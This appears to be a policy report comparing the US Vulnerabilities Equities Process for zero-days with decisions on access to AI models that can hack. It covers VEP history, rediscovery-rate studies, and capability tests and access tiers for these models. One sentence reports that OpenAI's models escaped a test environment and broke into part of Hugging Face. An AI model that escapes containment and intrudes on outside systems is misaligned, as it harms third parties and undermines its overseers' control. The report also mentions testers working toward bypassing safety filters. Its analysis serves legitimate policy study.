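# Equities review for access to AI models with offensive cyber capabilities

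## Zero-days, AI models that can hack, and decisions about access

An equities review is a standing procedure in which government agencies with opposed interests weigh a case against written criteria and reach one decision. Since 2008 the United States has built up such a review for secret software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an agency learns of a flaw, the government uses the VEP to decide whether to keep it for its own hacking or tell the company that could fix it. In 2026 AI models became able to find and use such flaws in large numbers, and the companies that make the models, later joined by officials, began deciding who could use the models and when. There is no equivalent of the VEP for those decisions.

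### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Some software flaws let a person make a computer do things its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. A flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could repair it knows about it. The software's makers have had zero days to work on it, so no patch (corrected code) exists.

In 2017, a flaw now called Copy Fail entered the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's server hardware. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use it to take full control. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found it nine years later with the help of the firm's AI code scanner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*. Lee told the Linux security team privately on March 23, 2026, as part of coordinated disclosure, in which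 the finder reports a flaw in private and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline.

UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* dates the maintainers' patch to April 1 and Theori's public disclosure to April 29. By then, CyberScoop reported, the major Linux distributions, the packaged versions people install, had issued patches. A working exploit was on the open internet within 24 hours. On May 1 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure, added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws attackers are already using. CISA gave federal agencies until May 15 to deal with it, according to the catalog entry, *CVE-2026-31431*.

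The fix existed six weeks before the federal deadline, but some users could not have installed it much before then. *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE Across Mainstream Distros* (NewMaxx, 2026) notes that Microsoft planned to ship its patched version of the Linux kernel for Windows on May 12.

Attackers exploit other flaws faster. Lachlan Davidson reported React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used toolkit for building websites, to Meta on November 29, 2025, and the patch came out on December 3. According to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a genuine public exploit was circulating about 30 hours later. Some attackers did not wait for it, and the security company Socura describes attempts against decoy servers within hours of the patch. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response center, JPCERT/CC,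 describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period and caused overlapping incidents.

A patch can help attackers because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. Turning that information into an exploit used to take skilled people weeks. Anthropic's security researchers tested how much AI shortens the work by giving its model Claude Mythos Preview patches for flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. The model produced its first working demonstration against the Windows kernel in 31 minutes and went on to build eight distinct exploits, the slowest in under six hours, for about $2,000 each. It also turned 18 Firefox patches into eight exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), which first reported the results, says installation lags because administrators have to test patches so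 that they do not crash systems, and many fixes require downtime. Most attacks use flaws that already have a patch. Once a flaw is disclosed, attackers try to exploit it before defenders install the patch, and a model of this kind helps attackers more unless defenders also get faster at installing.

Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Lee had to work out how to take over a machine to show that the mistake in the kernel mattered. An administrator can check that a patch worked by running the exploit and watching it fail. Running the same file without the permission of the machine's owner would be a crime.

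### Why one government wants a flaw both fixed and kept

In an equities review, an equity is an interest that an agency or group has in the outcome of a decision. Suppose a US agency had found Copy Fail in 2020. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks, could have used it to take full control of foreign servers to which it already had limited access. But the NSA also helps defend the government's most sensitive systems, so its own interests would have conflicted. CISA would have wanted the flaw fixed in federal offices, hospitals and water utilities. The Commerce Department might have worried about American technology firms, whose foreign customers could reasonably ask what else the US government knew about the products they were buying.

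No compromise satisfies all of them, because Linux is the same software everywhere. A patch that protects a hospital in Ohio also protects the foreign ministry that the NSA would like to read. Keeping the flaw leaves both exposed, and it amounts to a bet that nobody else will find it. (The NSA's term for a flaw that it believes only the United States can exploit is "nobody but us", or NOBUS.)

The VEP exists to settle such cases. Its charter (United States Government, 2017) favors disclosing a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it.

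### What a model with hacking skills does

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. When a model with strong cyber skills is given a target and the usual software tools, it reads code or probes a running system, identifies a possible weakness, writes and runs a test, and tries again if the test fails. The best models combine several flaws into a complete break-in without human guidance.

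The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured models' cyber capabilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the model whose restricted release in April 2026 was the first in that year's series of access decisions. In one kind of test, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network on which a full takeover needs 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulation had no defenders watching and no penalty for tripping alarms, and the model got stuck on a second network that included industrial equipment. A newer version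 of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

By September OpenAI had a model, Astra, that could defeat hardened software. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and chained them together, so that opening a single file in the browser let Astra run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

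The number of flaws these models can find and exploit matters as much as their skill. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's newest models had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and produced exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI reported all of them to the software's owners, who patched them. Copy Fail, a single flaw in the same kernel, kept security teams busy for weeks.

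Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, told Congress in June that these advances should not have been a surprise. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), cited researchers who had predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later; Mythos scored 93%. AISI's measure, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish, suggests otherwise. The institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The two measures cover different skills, so both readings may be right. Either way, if a review takes a year, the model will be out of date by the time the review ends.

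The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in cyberattacks or cyber defense (*AI and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

These models can also cause harm without a human attacker, whereas a zero-day held by a government does nothing until somebody uses it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and code.

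### The forms that access takes

| Form of access | Who can use the hacking skills | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone with an account | Can monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Public version with safeguards | In principle nobody, unless they get past the filters | The same, and can adjust the filters |
| Trusted access | Vetted organizations or people | Can add or remove users and limit their tasks |
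| Government-only use | Agencies, often for a set period before others | Depends on the agreement |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing, once copies exist |

Until recently, developers normally offered their models to everyone, without filters that block hacking requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 this way, and the model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated network.

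The clearest case of one model released in two forms is Anthropic's June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. In Fable 5, separate AI systems filter out dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model to answer, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for Mythos 5. The arrangement depends on how well Fable 5's filters work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

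Trusted access also comes in levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a demonstration exploit of the React2Shell vulnerability. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless checks. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, ran it. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

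The label "trusted access" can also mislead. In August OpenAI split its program for defenders into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both count as trusted access, but Blue was nearly as restricted as the public model on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The public model responded to 1.5% of them, Blue to 2% and Red to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

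So far, government-only use has mostly meant that the government gets access before others do. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government access before other trusted partners receive it. This provision applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates based on classified tests, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's senior adviser on cybersecurity policy) and others. Private companies are sometimes among the first users too. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's full cyber skills included both the US government and private companies.

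Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is the form of access that nobody can revoke. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also tests open-weight models jointly with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government and gives developers a voluntary point of contact with the government.

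That gap is roughly the longest head start vetted defenders could have, counted from their first access to a capability until attackers have access to an equivalent one. The limit could be longer for the newest skills, since AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. It could be shorter if attackers steal a model or get past its filters.

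### One defect, or a tool that finds many

Each case in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) concerns one defect. Officials know which software contains it and what it lets an attacker do, and they mainly decide whether to tell the vendor. People deciding on access to an AI model must set who may use it, with which capabilities, from what date and on what conditions. The model can find many defects, and they cannot know in advance which ones it will find.

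The interests involved still look similar to those in decisions about zero-days. The NSA decides which models count as covered, and its deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to give their own staff the most advanced models (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Hospitals and utilities want the same models to defend their systems, and developers want to sell them.

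Executive Order 14409 gives roles to the NSA, CISA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director. Its provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released the resulting framework in mid-October, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It is unclear whether agencies with opposed interests could use written criteria to decide who gets a model that can hack, and when, before anyone has seen the flaws it will find.

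## How the United States began reviewing its zero-days, 2008 to 2017

For much of the Cold War, American spies could break an adversary's communications without putting Americans at risk, because the Soviet Union used its own equipment. The internet later put Americans and their adversaries on the same products. US agencies have used software flaws for hacking since at least the 1990s, and for years the director of the NSA decided which ones to report to the vendor. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey 2016), a study by a Columbia University researcher and his students, describes a strong internal procedure at the agency in the early 2000s, in which no other department had a formal say. According to Government Technology, Dickie George, who handled the NSA's disclosures to companies until 2011, told reporters that anyone at the agency who found a flaw in a product had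 to report it to a review board.

### The 2010 policy

Other departments got a role through a plan to use offensive hacking skills for defense. On January 8, 2008, President George W. Bush issued a classified order, *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (White House, 2008), which set up a government-wide cybersecurity initiative and called for a joint plan to use offensive capabilities to defend US information systems. The officials who wrote the plan recommended a "Vulnerabilities Equities Process" to settle conflicts over newly found flaws. According to Schwartz and Knake's *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), a working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, drafted the rules in 2008 and 2009. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security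 Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy.

The resulting policy took effect on February 16, 2010. Most of it is public in the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), a partly redacted release. An agency had to submit any flaw that was newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, ran the secretariat and had until the end of the next working day to pass the details to the other participants. Experts from the agencies discussed the flaw and sent a recommendation to the Equities Review Board, whose members were senior officials with authority to commit their agencies. If the board could not agree, the majority decided. An agency that disagreed could appeal, but the government has never released the name of the body that heard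 appeals.

The rules also barred agencies that wanted a flaw fixed from telling the vendor until the process was complete, although agencies could still act at once against an attack in progress. To save time, the board could allow disclosure without its own decision when the experts unanimously recommended it.

Agencies did not have to submit flaws discovered before the policy took effect, but they were expected to volunteer those they judged especially dangerous. Healey adds that the process probably excluded products that the United States and its allies neither made nor used, so the NSA could have kept a flaw in a Russian air defense system without submitting it for review. The secretariat was supposed to record when each flaw was "up for review", but according to Healey the government did not periodically review flaws it had decided to keep.

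### Four years of little use

The agencies then largely ignored the policy. A former NSC staffer told Healey that the process was "dormant" in the years after 2010, while the NSA continued its internal reviews without formally including anyone else. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gave *Wired* a milder account in 2014, quoted by Schwartz and Knake. He said agencies had "probably" been disclosing flaws by default but had not kept each other informed as the policy required. By either account, the departments responsible for defense had little chance to object when the NSA wanted to keep a flaw secret.

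Edward Snowden's leaks of NSA documents in 2013 brought the subject back. One document showed that the agency had budgeted $25.1 million that year for buying software flaws. Obama appointed a five-member group to review US surveillance. Recommendation 30 of its December 2013 report was that NSC staff should manage a process for such flaws, but the report did not mention that one already existed. The group proposed that the government normally get zero-days patched quickly. In rare cases, it could briefly use one for high-priority intelligence after a review by senior officials from all the relevant departments. Lawfare's *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?* recounts that two of the members, Richard Clarke and Peter Swire, also argued in the press that the White House should make these decisions instead of the NSA.

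Obama adopted a new policy in January 2014, but it was classified. The first public sign of it came on March 11, when Vice Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead the NSA, told senators that the default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies used. Rogers said that when the NSA kept a flaw secret, it would look for other ways to reduce the risk to US systems.

### Heartbleed and Daniel's nine questions

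In April 2014 a private security firm announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software library, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to read information that the encryption was supposed to protect. Bloomberg News reported within days that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. ODNI denied this and said no part of the government had known of the flaw before it became public. According to Healey, the government had never before said publicly whether it held a particular flaw.

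The NSC said on April 12 that the government should disclose flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need" (*NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities*, 2014). That exception is wider than the one in Recommendation 30, which covered only brief use for high-priority intelligence.

On April 28 the White House published a post by its coordinator. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, listed what he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw:

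1. How much do the core internet, other critical infrastructure, the US economy and national security systems rely on the vulnerable product?
2. Does the flaw create a significant risk if nobody patches it?
3. How much harm could a hostile state or a criminal group do if it knew of the flaw?
4. Would the US government be likely to notice someone else using it?
5. How badly does the government need the intelligence it expects to get?
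6. Could it get the same intelligence another way?
7. Could it use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it?
8. How likely is someone else to find the flaw?
9. Can anyone patch it or otherwise limit the damage?

Daniel did not weight the questions and wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules". Schwartz and Knake pointed out that these were the questions he himself would ask, and that they might not bind another official or the next administration. The eighth question was hard to answer in 2014 because researchers had not yet published the main measurements of how often two parties find the same flaw.

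The White House also changed who made the decisions. Daniel now chaired the review board, and the NSA kept only the secretariat. The Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure, gained influence. One former official told Reuters it was often the most vigorous "dove" in the room.

Most of what outsiders know about the 2010 policy comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records on May 6, 2014, and sued ODNI and the NSA on July 1. The government first said the whole policy was classified, then released a version in September 2015 with every reference to offensive use blacked out. EFF showed that two of the hidden words were already public in the 2008 directive. In January 2016 the government restored most of the text, including an acknowledgment that law enforcement might also want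 to use flaws, which EFF took as official confirmation that intelligence agencies were not the only users. The court's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016), issued in March, upheld the remaining redactions in the policy, which was by then the only document still in dispute.

### What "91 percent" counted

On October 30, 2015, the NSA published a figure for the first time. According to the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), it had historically released more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and that were in products made or used in the United States. The rest were flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them, or that the agency had kept for national security reasons. (Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) reported it as the figure for the previous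 year alone, which does not match the NSA's wording.)

A percentage without a total does not show the size of the stockpile. Keeping nine percent could mean keeping nine flaws out of 100 or 450 out of 5,000. The flaws also differ in value. Schneier (2016) argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the agency gives up nothing by disclosing flaws it cannot exploit, and that each such disclosure raises the percentage. The NSA could have reported the same 91 percent while keeping every flaw that worked against a major product.

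The NSA also did not say when it disclosed the flaws. *NSA says how often, not when, it discloses software flaws* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters investigation, cited current and former officials who said that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before reporting them. A former White House official thought it reasonable to assume that this was true of much of the 91 percent. The longer the agency uses a flaw before reporting it, the more time others have to find it, and the more time targets have to detect the attack and copy the technique.

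EFF also objected that the NSA's count left out flaws that never entered the agency's internal review. Its other complaint, about open-source projects with foreign contributors, is weaker because it misquoted the NSA as counting products "made and used" in the United States. The NSA had written "made or used", which covers foreign software that Americans use.

### Healey's estimate of the stockpile

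At the Def Con hacker conference in August 2016, Healey asked the audience how many secret flaws the NSA held. Some people raised their hands for thousands, most for hundreds and nobody for dozens, according to *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (Hackett, 2016). Healey's answer was dozens, though he said he had expected hundreds himself.

Healey estimated that the government kept "dozens" of new flaws a year before 2014. He started from the $25.1 million in the leaked budget, which he thought could buy 50 to 250 flaws a year, at roughly $500,000 to $100,000 each. He assumed that the NSA found about as many on its own and that the FBI and CIA together bought a similar number, for a total of 150 to 750 a year. If the government kept 9 percent of these, it would have added 14 to 68 a year, which agrees with his estimate.

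The estimate's weak point is the 9 percent figure. An agency that buys flaws to hack with them has little reason to disclose nine in ten, even if the published figure includes purchases, as one former official told Reuters. If the government kept most of the flaws it bought, it could have kept hundreds a year. Healey considered the low hundreds possible but unlikely, and he had only moderate confidence in the estimate.

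He had high confidence that the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year from 2014 on. His main evidence was a leaked figure for one year, probably 2015, in which the White House reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two. A former NSC staffer who had worked on the process later cited the same figure in published articles. But a serving official told Reuters in 2015 that the share of serious flaws disclosed had not changed much since the White House took over the review. Both accounts can be right, since a rise in disclosure from 91 to 98 percent looks small but cuts the share kept from 9 percent to 2. It is harder to explain why the White House reviewed only about 100 flaws if the agencies were acquiring 150 or more. Acquisitions may have fallen, or some flaws may never have reached the board.

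Healey estimated the total from yearly additions by assuming that flaws quickly become worthless. Half of an unused stock would be worthless after about 12 months, and using a flaw would shorten its life further. He concluded that the total could hardly exceed 50 or 60. This result depends heavily on the rate of decay. If the government adds 30 flaws a year, the total levels off at 60 when half the stock becomes worthless each year, but at 300 when only a tenth does. Healey also left out military systems, foreign products that Americans rarely use, and exploits for flaws that were already public.

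Some former intelligence officers thought even a stockpile of dozens was too small. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that there was no clear evidence that Russia and China were using the same flaws as the United States, so disclosing them gave up intelligence without depriving any rival of a flaw it was using. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey that the agency's people were "not the smartest guys on the planet", and that the review process existed to check the agency's power against other national priorities.

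### The FBI's iPhone tool

In March 2016 the FBI broke into an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. It used a tool from an outside company, for which it reportedly paid a six-figure sum. The FBI bought only the use of the tool and signed an agreement that kept it from learning how the tool worked. The FBI's director, James Comey, said it did this to save money. Officials then decided that a review would be pointless because the FBI knew too little about the flaw to submit it.

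Inglis thought the case should have gone to the board. Healey noted that, under the White House's own policy, the board would probably have decided to tell Apple. Any agency could avoid review by renting a hacking tool instead of buying the flaw behind it, no matter how many Americans used the product. Schwartz and Knake proposed that the president forbid such agreements and require agencies to obtain the right to disclose whatever they bought.

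### From the Shadow Brokers to NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published 15 exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA. Some relied on zero-days in Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network. The files dated from 2013, before the White House took over the decisions. By Daniel's questions, these flaws were natural candidates for disclosure, since American companies and infrastructure operators used the firewalls for protection.

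The NSA had known for three years that outsiders might have the tools, according to news reports that Healey cites. It did not warn Cisco. It adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, saw no sign of their use against US or allied targets, and concluded that it had no immediate duty to tell the manufacturers. Healey thought this might count as successful risk management, because the NSA kept using the flaws and apparently nobody else did. But monitoring could not stop the Shadow Brokers from publishing the exploits.

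The group's most damaging release concerned Windows. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and it let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, with extraordinary intelligence results, and had alerted Microsoft after learning of the theft. The events of that spring followed quickly:

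| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| June 27 | NotPetya begins to spread |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts. The British health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The risk-modeling firm Cyence estimated worldwide losses of up to $4 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

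NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no working way to recover their files. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed to *Wired* an estimate of $10 billion in total damage. The Russian hacking group APT28 also used EternalBlue, more quietly, to get into hotel networks and steal login details, ASIS International reported.

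The case against keeping the flaw secret is that Windows was so widely used. Hospitals, companies and the government itself depended on it, so the answers to Daniel's first three questions favored disclosure. The answer to his fifth favored secrecy, because the tool produced so much intelligence. Nobody outside the government knows whether the board ever considered EternalBlue. If the *Post*'s dates are right, the NSA had it by early 2012, when the process was dormant. An earlier report to Microsoft would have given users years to install the fix or replace old machines before a finished exploit became public.

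WannaCry and NotPetya, however, are poor evidence that rivals soon find the same flaws independently, because their makers used an NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers had published. Marshall Erwin, a former US intelligence analyst then at Mozilla, explained in The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* that the argument over disclosure had centered on independent discovery before the leak. Theft is a separate risk, and none of Daniel's nine questions covered how well the agency could guard the flaws it kept. Other organizations also lost such tools. In 2015 hackers stole at least three zero-days from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software, and in 2017 WikiLeaks published what it said were CIA hacking techniques, including unknown flaws.

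Much of the damage also came after a fix existed. WannaCry started 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft released a free public patch for Windows XP, one of the unsupported versions, only once WannaCry was spreading. Patching most of a network was not enough to stop NotPetya, which could use passwords stolen from one infected machine to enter patched ones.

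On November 15, 2017, the White House released a new charter for the process, replacing the policy of February 16, 2010. National Law Review's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) linked the release to criticism over attacks that used withheld flaws and to calls for transparency.

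## How often someone else finds a secret flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is a bet that nobody else will find it, and Michael Daniel's eighth question was how likely someone else was to find it. The rediscovery rate, also called the collision rate, is the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds within a given time.

The rate also affects Aitel and Tait's objection that disclosure can give up intelligence without disarming a rival. Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that disclosure does disarm the rival if the United States and the adversary have mostly the same flaws, because Americans can then patch the flaws the adversary could use. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough.

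### RAND's 207 private exploits

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, obtained data from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Outsiders almost never see such data. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

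Ablon and Bogart checked the status of each exploit as of March 2016. Other people had publicly disclosed the flaws behind 75 of them, and the group itself had disclosed 8. Another 66 were still secret and still worked on current software. Of the rest, 13 were in products that nobody maintained any more, 21 had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code without noticing the flaw, and the status of 24 was unclear.

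To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an agency that clears publicly known exploits from its stock once a year. They divided the data into one-year windows, dropped the exploits that had become public in earlier windows, and calculated the share that became public in each. The result depended heavily on the length of the window, so a rediscovery rate means little without a time period. The median was 5.76 percent with one-year windows (usually quoted as 5.7), 0.87 percent with 90-day windows, and 40 percent with all 14 years as a single window.

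Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit lasts, based on the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or made public by someone else. Because many were still secret when the study ended, they used survival analysis, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

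These two results are hard to reconcile. If 5.7 percent of flaws became public every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 percent. The study's year-by-year table also suggests a higher rate. In that table, 26 of the 127 exploits became public in their first year, and the estimated chance of surviving five years was 50 percent.

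The gap arises partly because the 5.7 percent is a share of everything the group held, including exploits for abandoned products and exploits whose status was unclear. The survival analysis leaves those out, which may make it somewhat too pessimistic. The 5.7 percent is also a median across years that varied widely. The survival figures are the better guide for an official deciding about a newly found flaw, because they track each flaw from the day it was discovered. The 5.7 percent describes a stock of flaws of mixed ages, from which many of the easily found ones have already dropped out.

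The type of flaw may not help an official predict how long it will stay secret. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in how long exploits lasted when they compared them by the kind of programming mistake, the operating system, the way the exploit worked, and whether the source code was public. But each category had so few exploits that they could have missed a real difference. Flaws bought from outsiders did seem to have short lives. The group had bought nine, and the seven that became public lasted 521 days on average. Nine purchases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern could matter to US agencies because they also buy flaws.

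### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used records of flaws reported to software developers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, one of which could be the developer's own security team. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
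|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 percent. The figures in the table come from an October 2017 revision, which replaced higher figures published that July. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that the July figures were wrong because Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates and others were repeat reports from the same person. After the authors rechecked the records, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

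Duplicate reports are an imperfect measure of rediscovery. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the patch. Developers also fail to record some duplicates. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so the two OpenSSL duplicates in the table don't include it. The count can also be too high, as when a bug hunter reports one flaw under several names to collect more rewards.

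Herr and colleagues describe their results as the share of flaws rediscovered within a year, but most of the flaws were open for much less than a year. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, and only 10 of Chrome's 195 came after more than six months. If the first finder had kept a flaw secret, it would have stayed open and others would have had more time to find it. The true yearly rate for these products is therefore probably higher than the rate in the table, unless the people looking had already found nearly all the easy flaws.

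### Why the results differ

The two studies looked at different flaws. The private group chose flaws it could turn into working exploits, and about 60 percent of its exploits were for closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. The products in *Taking Stock* are mostly open source, and all the major vendors pay for reports of flaws, which attracts more people to look for the same ones.

The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public. Herr and colleagues accepted any two separate reports, even if both were private at the time. On the other hand, one exploit can depend on several flaws, and Ablon and Bogart counted the exploit as dead when any one of them became public, which raises their rate.

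Herr and colleagues did not think these differences explained everything. They objected most to RAND's figure of under 1 percent in 90 days, since their data showed 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android after three months. Much of the disagreement depends on which of RAND's numbers people quote. The 90-day figure describes a stock of exploits of mixed ages, while Herr and colleagues measured from the first report of each flaw. Measured from discovery, RAND's exploits had about a 21 percent chance of becoming public in the first year, close to the rate for Android.

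A later paper, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), used far more data, with 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox, running to September 2022. In the versions ordinary people use, 8.63 percent of Chromium flaws and 9.27 percent of Firefox flaws were found again by a different person. These rates are lower than those in *Taking Stock*, but they include minor flaws as well as serious ones. They are not full yearly rates either, because developers patched the flaws in an average of 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox.

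### The chance over several years

Governments can keep a flaw for much longer than a year. If the chance of rediscovery in any one year is r, the chance that a flaw gets through that year unfound is 1 − r. The chance that it gets through t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times, so the chance that someone finds it within t years is:

1 − (1 − r)^t

If the rediscovery rate is 5.7 percent a year, a flaw has a 0.943 chance of staying secret each year. Its chance of staying secret for five years is 0.943^5, or about 0.75, so the chance of rediscovery in that time is about 25 percent. The table gives the results for several rates.

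| Yearly rate | Basis | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Private exploits, whole stock | 11% | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | Reported flaws, all four products | 24% | 49% | 74% |
| 13.5% | Private exploits, from average life | 25% | 52% | 77% |
| 15% | Round figure, for comparison | 28% | 56% | 80% |
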